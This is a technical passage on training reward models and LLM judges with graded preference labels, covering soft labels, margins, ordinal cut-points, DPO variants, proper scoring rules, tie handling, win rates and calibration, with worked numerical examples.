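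Averaging grades requires an assumption about how far apart they are. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) codes three grades in each direction as −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. It averages the three most similar grades for each pair and rounds to a whole number. If two annotators find A slightly better and one finds B slightly better, the result rounds to 0 despite the majority for A. The researchers excluded pairs that rounded to 0, 22 per cent of the samples, from training. Filtering also accounts for much of the apparent agreement on strength. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw grades and 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying grades, disputed pairs and zeros.

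### Four losses for one pair

Suppose an annotator grades A "better" than B, the middle of three grades, and a reward model currently scores A higher by a gap of d. With σ for the logistic function, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores the grade:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\ln \sigma(d).$$

This loss falls as d grows and never reaches a minimum, so a hard label always pushes the gap wider, though more weakly as the gap grows.

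With a soft label p, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-d).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when the model's probability σ(d) equals the label p. If the developer's table converts "better" to 0.7, the gap settles at ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Widening the gap beyond that increases the loss, so training pulls the scores back together. Clamping a model's labels, as in the early experiments on AI feedback, limits the gap in the same way.

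Llama 2 instead subtracted a margin m that grows with the grade:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln\sigma(d - m).$$

The margin m shifts the hard-label loss to the right, so a gap of d + m gives the same loss that a gap of d would give without the margin. The loss keeps falling after the gap exceeds m, so the margin isn't a target.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* multiplied the loss by the grade:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -m\ln\sigma(d).$$

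With weights of 1, 2 and 3, a pair graded "much better" counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

The table below shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap for this pair, with m = 2 for "better". A negative push narrows the gap.

| Loss | Push at d = 0.5 | Push at d = 3 | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.38 | 0.05 | nowhere, it keeps widening |
| Soft label of 0.7 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 0.85 |
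| Margin of 2 | 0.82 | 0.27 | nowhere, it keeps widening |
| Weight of 2 | 0.76 | 0.09 | nowhere, it keeps widening |

When annotators disagree, their hard labels can together have the same effect as a soft label. If 70 of 100 annotators give a hard label for A and 30 give one for B, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, as it is with a soft label of 0.7. But most pairs get only one hard label, which a large model can memorize.

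Margins distort the result even with many annotators. If the same 70 and 30 people all say "slightly better" and the margin for that grade is 1, the gap settles at 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.70. Weights preserve the 0.70 if everyone uses the same grade. Otherwise, the result depends on both how many people prefer each response and how strongly they prefer it. If the 70 find A slightly better (weight 1) and the 30 find B much better (weight 3), B wins by 90 to 70. This is reasonable if the reward is supposed to measure strength of preference, but wrong if it is supposed to predict how people would vote.

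The measured benefits of margins and weights were modest. Meta tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for its four grades) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). Average accuracy was 62.5 per cent without margins, 63.0 with small margins and 62.9 with large ones. The large margins raised accuracy most on pairs graded "significantly better", from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent, and slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. They also split the reward scores into two extreme groups, which *Llama 2* describes as a possible problem for reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

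In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.5 on RewardBench with the hard-label loss, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with weights. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised the scores to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. Weights scored highest both times, but the researchers later stopped using RewardBench because the best models had nearly saturated it and some of its pairs contained clues that gave away the answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly on strong preferences, and that combining them with margins worked particularly well on those pairs.

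### The wisdom-of-the-crowd condition

Soft labels have a clear justification if they are right on average. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, A, B] = P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x),$$

where x is the prompt, Z is the number that a random annotator's grade converts to, and the right-hand side is the share of the population that prefers A. They call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but the 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

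Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A, and the grades convert to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average label matches that share if, for example, 80 per cent of annotators choose the grade worth 0.75 and the other 20 per cent choose a tie, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. Hard labels also average 0.7 if 70 per cent of annotators choose A. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so graded and hard labels give any reward model the same expected loss and the same target gap of 0.85.

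Graded labels have lower variance than hard labels. In this example, one hard label has a variance of 0.21 and one graded label has a variance of 0.01, so a single graded label estimates the share as precisely as the average of 21 hard labels. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, if the condition holds, replacing hard labels with graded ones never increases Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise.

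The researchers tested the benefit by training two small models on simulated labels. They drew the labels from "true" probabilities supplied by a 27-billion-parameter reward model, so that the condition held.

| Labels | RewardBench accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
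| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level, a tie. The differences were much smaller on new pairs from the training distribution, where the Llama model's accuracy ranged from 93.3 to 93.8 per cent. The experiment shows how much grades help if annotators satisfy the condition, but not whether they do, because no annotators took part.

The condition must hold for each pair separately, so grades that are too high on one pair cannot make up for grades that are too low on another. Annotators also have to grade the share of people who would agree with them rather than the size of the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would think the answer better. This is sensible, but it asks annotators to predict other people's preferences, and those with a strong preference of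 their own may do that badly.

Annotators may instead use "slightly better" for gaps that are small but certain. In the typo example, everyone prefers A but grades it only "slightly better", so the average label is 0.75 although the true share is close to 1. When the share is exactly 1, the condition holds only if every annotator chooses the top grade and that grade is worth 1. If the highest value in the table is 0.95, the condition fails for every pair on which more than 95 per cent of people agree.

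The reward model will learn a gap of 1.10 for the typo, though the vote share implies a far wider one. A developer who wants rewards to reflect strength of preference might want this, since fixing a typo should add little reward. But the model's 0.75 no longer predicts what share of people choose A, and a pair on which a quarter of people prefer B gets the same score. Averaging the labels can also hide a majority when one side's preference is stronger. If 70 per cent of people find A slightly better (0.75) and 30 per cent find B much better (0), the average label is 0.525, nearly a tie.

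Instructions that define grades by the size of the difference encourage this use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* ties "better" and "much better" to points of helpfulness, so its grades probably don't satisfy the condition.

### Learning the cut-points

Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered answers, avoids choosing a number for each grade. It assumes that an annotator perceives the gap d with some noise and reports the grade whose range the perceived gap falls in. The boundaries between the ranges are cut-points, which the method estimates from the data. With three grades in each direction and cut-points t₁ < t₂ < t₃,

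$$P(\text{A better by at least grade } k) = \sigma(d - t_k).$$

The probability of a particular grade is the difference between two such terms. If annotators treat the two answers symmetrically, the cut-points for grades in B's favour are −t₁, −t₂ and −t₃. With only one cut-point in each direction, the model is the Rao–Kupper model of ties.

For example, suppose the cut-points are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and d is 2. The probability of "much better" is σ(−1) = 0.27. The probability of at least "better" is σ(0.5) = 0.62, which leaves 0.35 for "better" itself. The probability of "slightly better" is 0.20, that of a tie is 0.11, and that of all grades in B's favour together is 0.08.

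Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed grade. For "better" this is

$$L_{\text{ordinal}} = -\ln\left[\sigma(d - t_2) - \sigma(d - t_3)\right],$$

which is lowest halfway between the two cut-points, at d = 2.25. "Better" therefore has a finite target, as it does with a soft label, but the target comes from how annotators used the grades. "Much better" has no upper cut-point, so it pushes the gap wider without limit, like a hard label.

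Afsharrad and colleagues applied this method to reward models in March 2026. They prove that if a model places every training pair in the correct range, multiplying all rewards and cut-points by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss further, so there is no finite solution. They prevent this by adding a penalty on large cut-points, which makes the cut-points depend partly on a setting the developer chooses. They present the method as an alternative to hand-picked margins and labels, but they still had to tune the penalty for each model and dataset.

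They tested three versions: the loss above with symmetric cut-points, the same loss with cut-points that could differ between the two directions, and an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a separate penalty for each cut-point according to whether the gap is on the correct side of it. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and evaluated them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark. Averaging the six results on each benchmark gives:

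| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Weighted loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Soft labels from a table | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The symmetric version had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but the other two ordinal versions did worse on average than margins and weights, so learning cut-points is evidently not enough by itself. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the symmetric version's lead over the best alternative, 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench, is small compared with the variation between models. The poor results for soft labels fit the suspicion that these grades describe the size of a difference, though other explanations are possible.

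The framework's clearest advantage is in predicting the grade itself. On HelpSteer2's test set, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade for 29.7 per cent of pairs and came within one grade for 72.5 per cent. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cut-points to models they had already trained with margins, weights or soft labels. The best of these predicted 16.1 per cent exactly and 48.7 per cent within one grade. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these models, because their cut-points were fitted to pairs the models had trained on, where gaps tend to be wider than on new pairs. Fitting them to held-out pairs might have closed part of the difference. On validation data from HelpSteer3, the symmetric version reached about 55 per cent exact and 85 per cent within one grade.

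The number of RewardBench pairs ranked wrongly fell from 433 to 282, which is better evidence of improvement than the smaller size of the symmetric version's errors. When the symmetric version ranked a pair wrongly, the average reward gap in the wrong direction was 0.50, against 3.83 for a model trained on hard labels. But the penalty keeps all of the symmetric version's rewards small, while hard labels let rewards grow freely. Dividing all of the hard-label model's rewards by eight would shrink its errors to about the same size without correcting any of them.

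The method still works well when annotators are consistently too generous or too strict. When the researchers shifted grades by one level, even for every training pair, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for clean data. For a dataset like HelpSteer3, where two companies may use the grades differently, the method could be extended to fit separate cut-points for each company.

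Even with learned cut-points, the model can't distinguish a small gap from an uncertain one. If everyone grades the typo pair "slightly better", the best-fitting gap under the example cut-points is 1.0. Because the model uses the same noise for every pair, it then predicts that only 24 per cent of annotators will choose "slightly better" and that 18 per cent will prefer the answer with the typo. Representing this pair correctly would require a second number for how much annotators vary on it.

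### Grading each output instead of the comparison

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), from February 2026, puts the ordered scale on each answer. Its reward model gives every answer a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings, and the probability that A wins is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_B(s').$$

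Training maximizes the probability that the preferred answer is rated higher than the other. Equal ratings count as failures, so a hard label still pushes the two answers' ratings towards opposite ends of the scale. Unlike a single score, a distribution of ratings can have two peaks, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others dislike.

The researchers also label answers as good, normal or bad, and use these labels to guide each answer's ratings into the matching part of the scale. The labels can indicate that both answers in a pair are bad even when one is preferred, which a grade for the comparison alone cannot do.

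Their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 per cent over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. Adding the quality labels lowered this to 73.9, but raised the average without RewardBench from 68.5 to 68.9. The labels thus add information about absolute quality with almost no loss of accuracy, but hardly improve the choice between answers. The method doesn't use grades such as "slightly better", so it doesn't compete directly with learned cut-points. A dataset with graded comparisons needs the March framework or one of the older losses.

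### Soft labels without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability during training as the reward. If π is the model in training, π₀ the model before training and β a constant, the gap between two answers is

$$h = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right],$$

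and the loss for a preference for A is −ln σ(h). Soft labels fit into this in the same way as before, with h in place of d. The resulting method, conservative DPO, stops widening the gap once σ(h) equals the label.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) was an early alternative. It replaces the probability of each answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, using the soft label p as the weight. Most terms cancel, leaving

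$$L = -\ln\sigma\big((2p - 1)h\big).$$

For p = 0.7 the factor is 0.4, and for p = 0.5 it is 0, so a tie has no effect on training, whereas conservative DPO would pull the gap for a tied pair back to zero. For labels above 0.5, the geometric method has no finite target for the gap. At p = 0.7, its push to widen the gap is 0.18 at h = 0.5 and 0.09 at h = 3. Conservative DPO would narrow the gap at h = 3.

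The argument for this design is that a language model has to write good answers, not reproduce the distribution of preferences. If the training data contain many mediocre answers, a model that fits the preferences accurately may still give a mediocre answer the highest probability. A small PaLM 2 model trained to write everyday plans beat a larger model's answers 83.2 per cent of the time with ordinary DPO, 76.0 per cent with conservative DPO and 85.5 per cent with geometric averaging. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were only 16.9, 17.2 and 19.3 per cent.

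The same large PaLM 2 model produced the soft labels and judged the results, so part of the gain may come from fitting that model's preferences. The ranking also reversed when the researchers used the trained models to classify preferences. Conservative DPO was the most accurate on average, while ordinary DPO fell from 94.0 per cent on familiar kinds of pairs to 61.6 per cent on pairs that included GPT-4's answers. The finite target of the ordinary soft-label loss is therefore an advantage for a developer who wants a number to use as c(A,B).

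Later work has mostly tried to measure preference strength better. In *LRHP*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) graded about 3,000 pairs on a four-point scale, trained a model to predict the grades of other pairs, and used the predictions as margins in DPO-style training. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues learn strength from indirect signals, such as how quickly annotators respond and how often they agree, which are easy to collect but noisy. Afsharrad and colleagues give a DPO version of their ordinal loss but have not tested it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is still to keep the winner and discard the grade.

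## Scoring partial preferences against a reference

If a judge reports c(A,B) = 0.7 and the reference label is A, the judge preferred the correct item with only partial confidence. Benchmarks differ in how much credit they give for this. The scoring rule also determines whether a judge scores best by reporting its actual confidence or by exaggerating it.

### Five rules

Accuracy with half credit treats a report above 0.5 as a verdict for A and a report below 0.5 as a verdict for B. A correct verdict earns 1 point, a report of exactly 0.5 earns half a point and a wrong verdict earns nothing. Exact match gives a point only if the verdict matches the reference label, so a tie is wrong whenever the reference label is A or B. The linear score is the judge's confidence in the winning answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, and the logarithmic score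 is −ln of the confidence in the winning answer. These last two are losses, so lower is better.

If A wins, the rules give these marks:

| Report c(A,B) | Half credit | Exact match | Linear | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

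When A has won, every rule here reasonably scores a report of 1 at least as well as a report of 0.7. The rules' incentives appear only in the average score over many pairs. Suppose A wins 70 per cent of the time in pairs like this one, and the judge knows it.

| Report c(A,B) | Half credit | Exact match | Linear | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
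| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a judge believes A is better with probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected linear score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1 gives 0.70, so exaggerating raises the expected score. The judge would also be right 58 per cent of the time if it picked A at random 70 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if it always picked A. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the best report under the linear score is always 0 or 1, and that a judge who reports this way is in effect scored on accuracy. The same is true of the mean absolute error between confidences and labels, which is 1 minus the linear score.

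### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if no report scores better on average than the judge's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The idea comes from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that forecasters couldn't exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

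The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. If A wins with probability p and the judge reports c, the expected loss is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The judge cannot control p(1 − p), and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. For p = 0.7, p(1 − p) is 0.21. Reporting c = 0.5 adds 0.04 and reporting c = 1 adds 0.09, as in the table.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The slope of its expected loss is (c − p)/(c(1 − c)), which is negative when c < p and positive when c > p, so the minimum is again at c = p.

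The two rules differ most on confident errors. If a judge reports 0.99 and B wins, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 0.9999, the Brier loss barely changes but the log loss doubles to 9.2. A single mistake made with complete certainty makes the judge's average log loss infinite, however good its other reports were. This is a problem for judges that round. If A wins 97 per cent of the time, rounding 0.97 up to 1 adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier loss but makes the expected log loss infinite. Evaluators can cap reports at, say, 0.99 or 0.999, but the choice of cap then determines whether the log loss for a completely confident mistake is 4.6 or 6.9. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

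Even two strictly proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect judges is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes the disagreement. If A wins 97 per cent of the time in a set of pairs, a judge that always reports 0.85 has a Brier loss of 0.044 and a log loss of 0.21. A judge that always reports 0.9999 has a Brier loss of 0.030 and a log loss of 0.28, so it is better under the Brier rule but worse under the log rule.

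Half-credit accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A judge who believes 0.7 maximizes their expected score by reporting 0.7, but reporting 0.51 or 0.99 would do equally well. The half point for a tie matches the zero-one score defined in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which splits the credit equally when two outcomes are equally likely. Exact match against a forced-choice reference is not even proper, because a judge who believes 0.5 scores zero for reporting it but would average half a point by naming either answer.

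### When to name a winner

Many judges can only reply A, B or tie, so they need a confidence threshold for naming a winner. Let p be the probability that the reference favours A, with p at least 0.5, and suppose the reference never ties.

With half credit, naming A scores p on average and a tie scores 0.5, so the judge should name A whenever p is above 0.5. Under squared error, with the verdicts coded 1, 0.5 and 0, naming A gives an average error of 1 − p and a tie always gives 0.25, so the judge should name A only when p is above 0.75. The Brier proof gives the same threshold, since the best code is the one nearest to p, and 0.75 is halfway between 0.5 and 1. A judge that is 60 per cent sure of A should therefore name A on a benchmark that gives half credit and declare a tie on one that uses squared error.

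In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, averaging over both answer orders before taking a verdict raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench by 16 percentage points, but it also raised mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. If the change mostly replaced ties with winners, these figures imply that it affected about three-quarters of the pairs and that about 72 per cent of the new winners were correct. That rate is between the two thresholds, high enough to raise accuracy but slightly too low to reduce squared error. Reporting the judge's average probability instead of a verdict kept the gain in accuracy and cut the error to 0.222.

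So two benchmarks can rank the same judges differently without either being wrong, but their scores may also measure different things. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports both accuracy and a Brier score. On English prompts, InternLM2-7B-Reward has higher accuracy than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (63.4 to 58.4 per cent) but a worse Brier score (0.16 to 0.06). These Brier scores can't be based on the same individual verdicts as the accuracy figures. A wrong verdict has a Brier loss of at least 0.25, so a model that is wrong on 41.6 per cent of pairs must score at least 0.10. The Brier column probably measures how well each reward model predicts the ranking of whole systems.

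### What benchmarks do with ties

Wang and colleagues give half credit for a tie, but *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts any tie for first place as incorrect, to avoid rewarding judges that fail to discriminate. Breaking ties at random would get around this rule. The study also averages scores from 1 to 10 over several calls. Averaging makes exact ties rarer whether or not it improves the judgment, so some of the measured gain from repeated calls may come only from having fewer ties.

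Papers also differ in how they score a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) counts inconsistent verdicts as incorrect. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) scores each order separately and averages the two, so the judge gets half a point.

That benchmark uses exact match against references that can be ties, so a judge can earn a point by correctly declaring one. The best strategy is to name the most likely of the three outcomes. Adding more labels also lowers the score for guessing. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task in which systems chose between A, B, "both are good" and "both are bad". Random guessing scored 25 per cent and the best official entry averaged 57 per cent, which would be a poor result on a two-way choice.

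Ignoring ties in the reference can hide large differences between judges. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example from machine translation, where up to 53 per cent of pairs had tied human scores. Suppose humans give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong on one of the 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong on six, because it gives different scores to the four translations that humans tied. Exact match gives the first metric 0.93 and the second 0.60. Three correlation measures that the field had used for years gave the first 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0.

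Some of these measures could also be gamed. When a metric gave all the translations of a sentence the same score, the correlation for that sentence was undefined and dropped out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets. This created ties mainly where translations were hard to tell apart, and the metric's average correlation rose by a wide margin.

Exact match has the opposite weakness for judges that report a number, because a judge that gives 0.503 to two equally good answers counts as having named a winner. Two translation metrics with continuous scores tied on at most 1.3 per cent of pairs, while one based on GPT-4 tied on 47 to 70 per cent. Deutsch and colleagues therefore automatically introduce ties into each metric's scores to maximise its agreement with people before comparing metrics. For c(A,B), this would mean treating scores in a band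 around 0.5 as ties and choosing the band's width on separate data.

### References that are fractions

If seven of ten annotators prefer A, an evaluator can score the judge against each vote, the fraction 0.7, or the majority label, A.

| Reference | Best report | Lowest Brier loss | Loss for reporting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate votes | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The fraction 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
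| The majority label | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

A loss of 0.21 is therefore perfect in the first row and terrible in the second. The logarithmic score can be misread in a similar way. When the reference is a fraction, it becomes the cross-entropy loss used with soft labels, and a judge that matches the reference exactly still gets a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible here.

When scored against the majority label, the honest judge in the table does worse than one that reports 1. The Brier score still rewards honest answers, but the majority label changes the question the judge is answering. If 70 per cent of a large population prefers A, a majority of ten random members will favour A with probability 0.85 and the ten will split evenly with probability 0.10. If an even split counts as half, the honest report is 0.90.

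The label also discards information the evaluator collected. According to *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), reducing a vote to a single label loses the minority responses, the strength of the winner and any principled way to handle ties. A model can even be marked wrong for choosing an option that received as many votes as the label.

Some evaluators avoid the problem by keeping only the pairs on which people agree, but this makes the test easier. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the unanimous MT-Bench comparisons, which were 62 per cent of the full set, though they computed squared error on the full set against the average human verdict. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a judge agreed with two human labellers 73.5 per cent of the time overall, but 84 per cent of the time (119 of 142 comparisons) when the labellers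 agreed with each other. The labellers agreed on only 55 per cent of the comparisons that were hardest for the judge, so no judge could have matched both of them on more than 55 per cent of those.

Some evidence suggests that models also learn from the votes that a majority label discards. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a model trained on vote fractions found 70.6 per cent of implicit arguments, compared with 60.8 per cent for one trained on majority labels, though their training objectives also differed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels improved agreement with annotators on contested comments but reduced it on unanimous ones. An overall average would have hidden most of this trade-off, which is a good reason to report the loss on contested and unanimous items separately.

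Fractions from a few annotators are noisy targets. With three annotators, as in the Yoruba sarcasm dataset *Yor-Sarc* (2026), the only possible values are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the true share is p and n people label the item, a judge that reports p exactly still has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.7, that is 0.07 with three annotators and 0.021 with ten. A judge can therefore have more than three times as much squared error on one dataset as on another only because fewer people labelled it.

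Evaluators with at least two votes per pair can correct for noise in the observed vote fraction. If f is that fraction and n is the number of votes, f(1 − f)/(n − 1) equals the noise on average. Subtracting it from the squared error and averaging over many pairs estimates the judge's mean squared error against the true shares. For seven votes out of ten, the correction is 0.023. A simpler check is to remove one vote at a time and see whether the conclusions change. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) did this with five annotations per item and found stable results.

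Majority labels from small panels are also noisy. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators gave each pair one of four verdicts. All three agreed on 39 per cent of pairs, which the paper compares favourably with the 6 per cent expected from random guessing. On another 53 per cent, two annotators agreed and the third dissented, and the remaining 8 per cent had no majority.

### Win rates

Ties cause the same trouble in comparing systems instead of judges. Suppose three models are each compared with the same baseline on 100 prompts.

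| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties as half | Ties as wins for neither | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 52 | 4 | 44 | 54.0% | **52.0%** | 54.2% |
| Y | 45 | 35 | 20 | **62.5%** | 45.0% | 69.2% |
| Z | 16 | 80 | 4 | 56.0% | 16.0% | **80.0%** |

X, Y and Z each rank first under a different convention. X wins most often, Y has the largest margin of wins over losses, and Z rarely differs from the baseline but is usually better when it does.

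Counting ties as half-wins, as Levtsov and Ustalov did, makes two opponents' win rates add up to 100 per cent, so 50 per cent always means parity. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems that propose research ideas and count a tie as a win for neither, so both sides can be below 50 per cent. They excluded one task on which five of the seven entries had a perfect score because of a leaked label. If they had included it, each perfect entry would have won at most two of its six comparisons, for a win rate of at most 33 per cent, or 67 per cent with ties as half-wins.

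Dropping ties is common too. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) computes win rates only where annotators saw a difference. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports shares of "decided cases", with the number of such cases next to each share. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether 80 per cent means 800 wins out of 1,000 or, as for model Z, 16 out of 20. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had a reflection step and could answer "Equal" picked the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29 per cent of pairs, so a win rate computed from those pairs alone would ignore most of the data.

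The convention for scoring ties can change a judge's apparent quality as much as a better model would. Landesberg reports that GPT-5's separate scores ranked 67.6 per cent of pairs correctly with ties dropped, and 55.2 per cent with ties counted as half. *SESSE* (2026), a method that breaks a judgment into smaller questions, was right on 66.3 per cent of the pairs it decided when used with the model Qwen2-VL-7B, and it tied on 21.3 per cent of all pairs. Giving those ties half credit would lower its accuracy to 62.8 per cent, and giving them no credit would lower it to 52.2 per cent. When the same model judged each tied pair as a whole, it was right on 66.7 per cent of them, so the tied pairs were not impossible to judge.

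### Whether accuracy is enough

If a developer uses the judge only to choose between two answers, nobody sees the confidence score. Accuracy is then all that matters, provided that the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

Accuracy fails as a score when the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. Suppose a system shows answer B and should switch to A only if the probability that A is better exceeds a threshold θ. This policy is right if a wrong switch carries a loss of θ and a missed switch a loss of 1 − θ. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that accuracy corresponds to the single case θ = 0.5. For medical answers, a wrong switch might be nine times as harmful as a missed one, which puts the threshold at 0.9. A judge that reports 0.6 for every pair would then never recommend a switch, even if it is as accurate as a judge that can distinguish pairs with a probability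 of 0.95 from pairs with a probability of 0.55.

The Brier score covers users with different thresholds. If A is better and the judge reports c, every user with a threshold above c misses the switch. Averaging their costs over all thresholds gives

$$\int_c^1 (1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{(1-c)^2}{2},$$

which is half the Brier loss. Gneiting and Raftery describe the Brier score in this way, as giving equal weight to every threshold. The logarithmic score weights them by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 count for much more. It is the better choice if the judge's extreme reports will trigger actions that nobody checks.

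Picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires only the right order, as Landesberg notes, not calibrated probabilities. But overall agreement with the reference can still be misleading. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across 5,000 prompts, largely because both were low for the same difficult prompts. Within a prompt the correlation was 0.27, and GPT-5 found the best of four answers 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the last two differ by only 0.01, while missing the first means choosing an answer at least 0.20 worse. Landesberg accounts for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement the judge achieves.

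*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses accuracy for most of its tests, which have one correct answer among four. For prompts with several correct answers, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets further credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A test of order alone would pass a model that scores one correct answer far above another, and the second only slightly above an incorrect one.

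Accuracy can also be too coarse for training a judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained by sampling several verdicts on each pair and reinforcing the better ones. In 78 per cent of cases, all the samples chose the same side, so rewarding only the correct side gave them all the same reward. The developers added a penalty for the distance between the judge's scores and the graded reference, so the model could still learn from those pairs.

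## Calibration, how it is tested and how it is repaired

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. For every value v that the judge reports,

$$P(\text{reference favours } A \mid c(A,B) = v) = v.$$

If the judge gives 0.7 to 1,000 pairs, A should win about 700 of them.

Many studies test a weaker condition that uses only w, the judge's confidence in the answer it picks. Of the verdicts with a w of 0.8, 80 per cent should be correct. A judge can meet this condition and still be badly calibrated in the stronger sense. Suppose A wins 90 per cent of the pairs with c(A,B) = 0.8, and 30 per cent of an equally large group with c(A,B) = 0.2. The verdicts are correct 90 per cent of the time in the first group and 70 per cent in the second. The average is the required 80 per cent, but the judge underestimates A's chance of winning by ten percentage points in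 both groups. A judge that favours the second answer shown would produce this pattern if A always came first.

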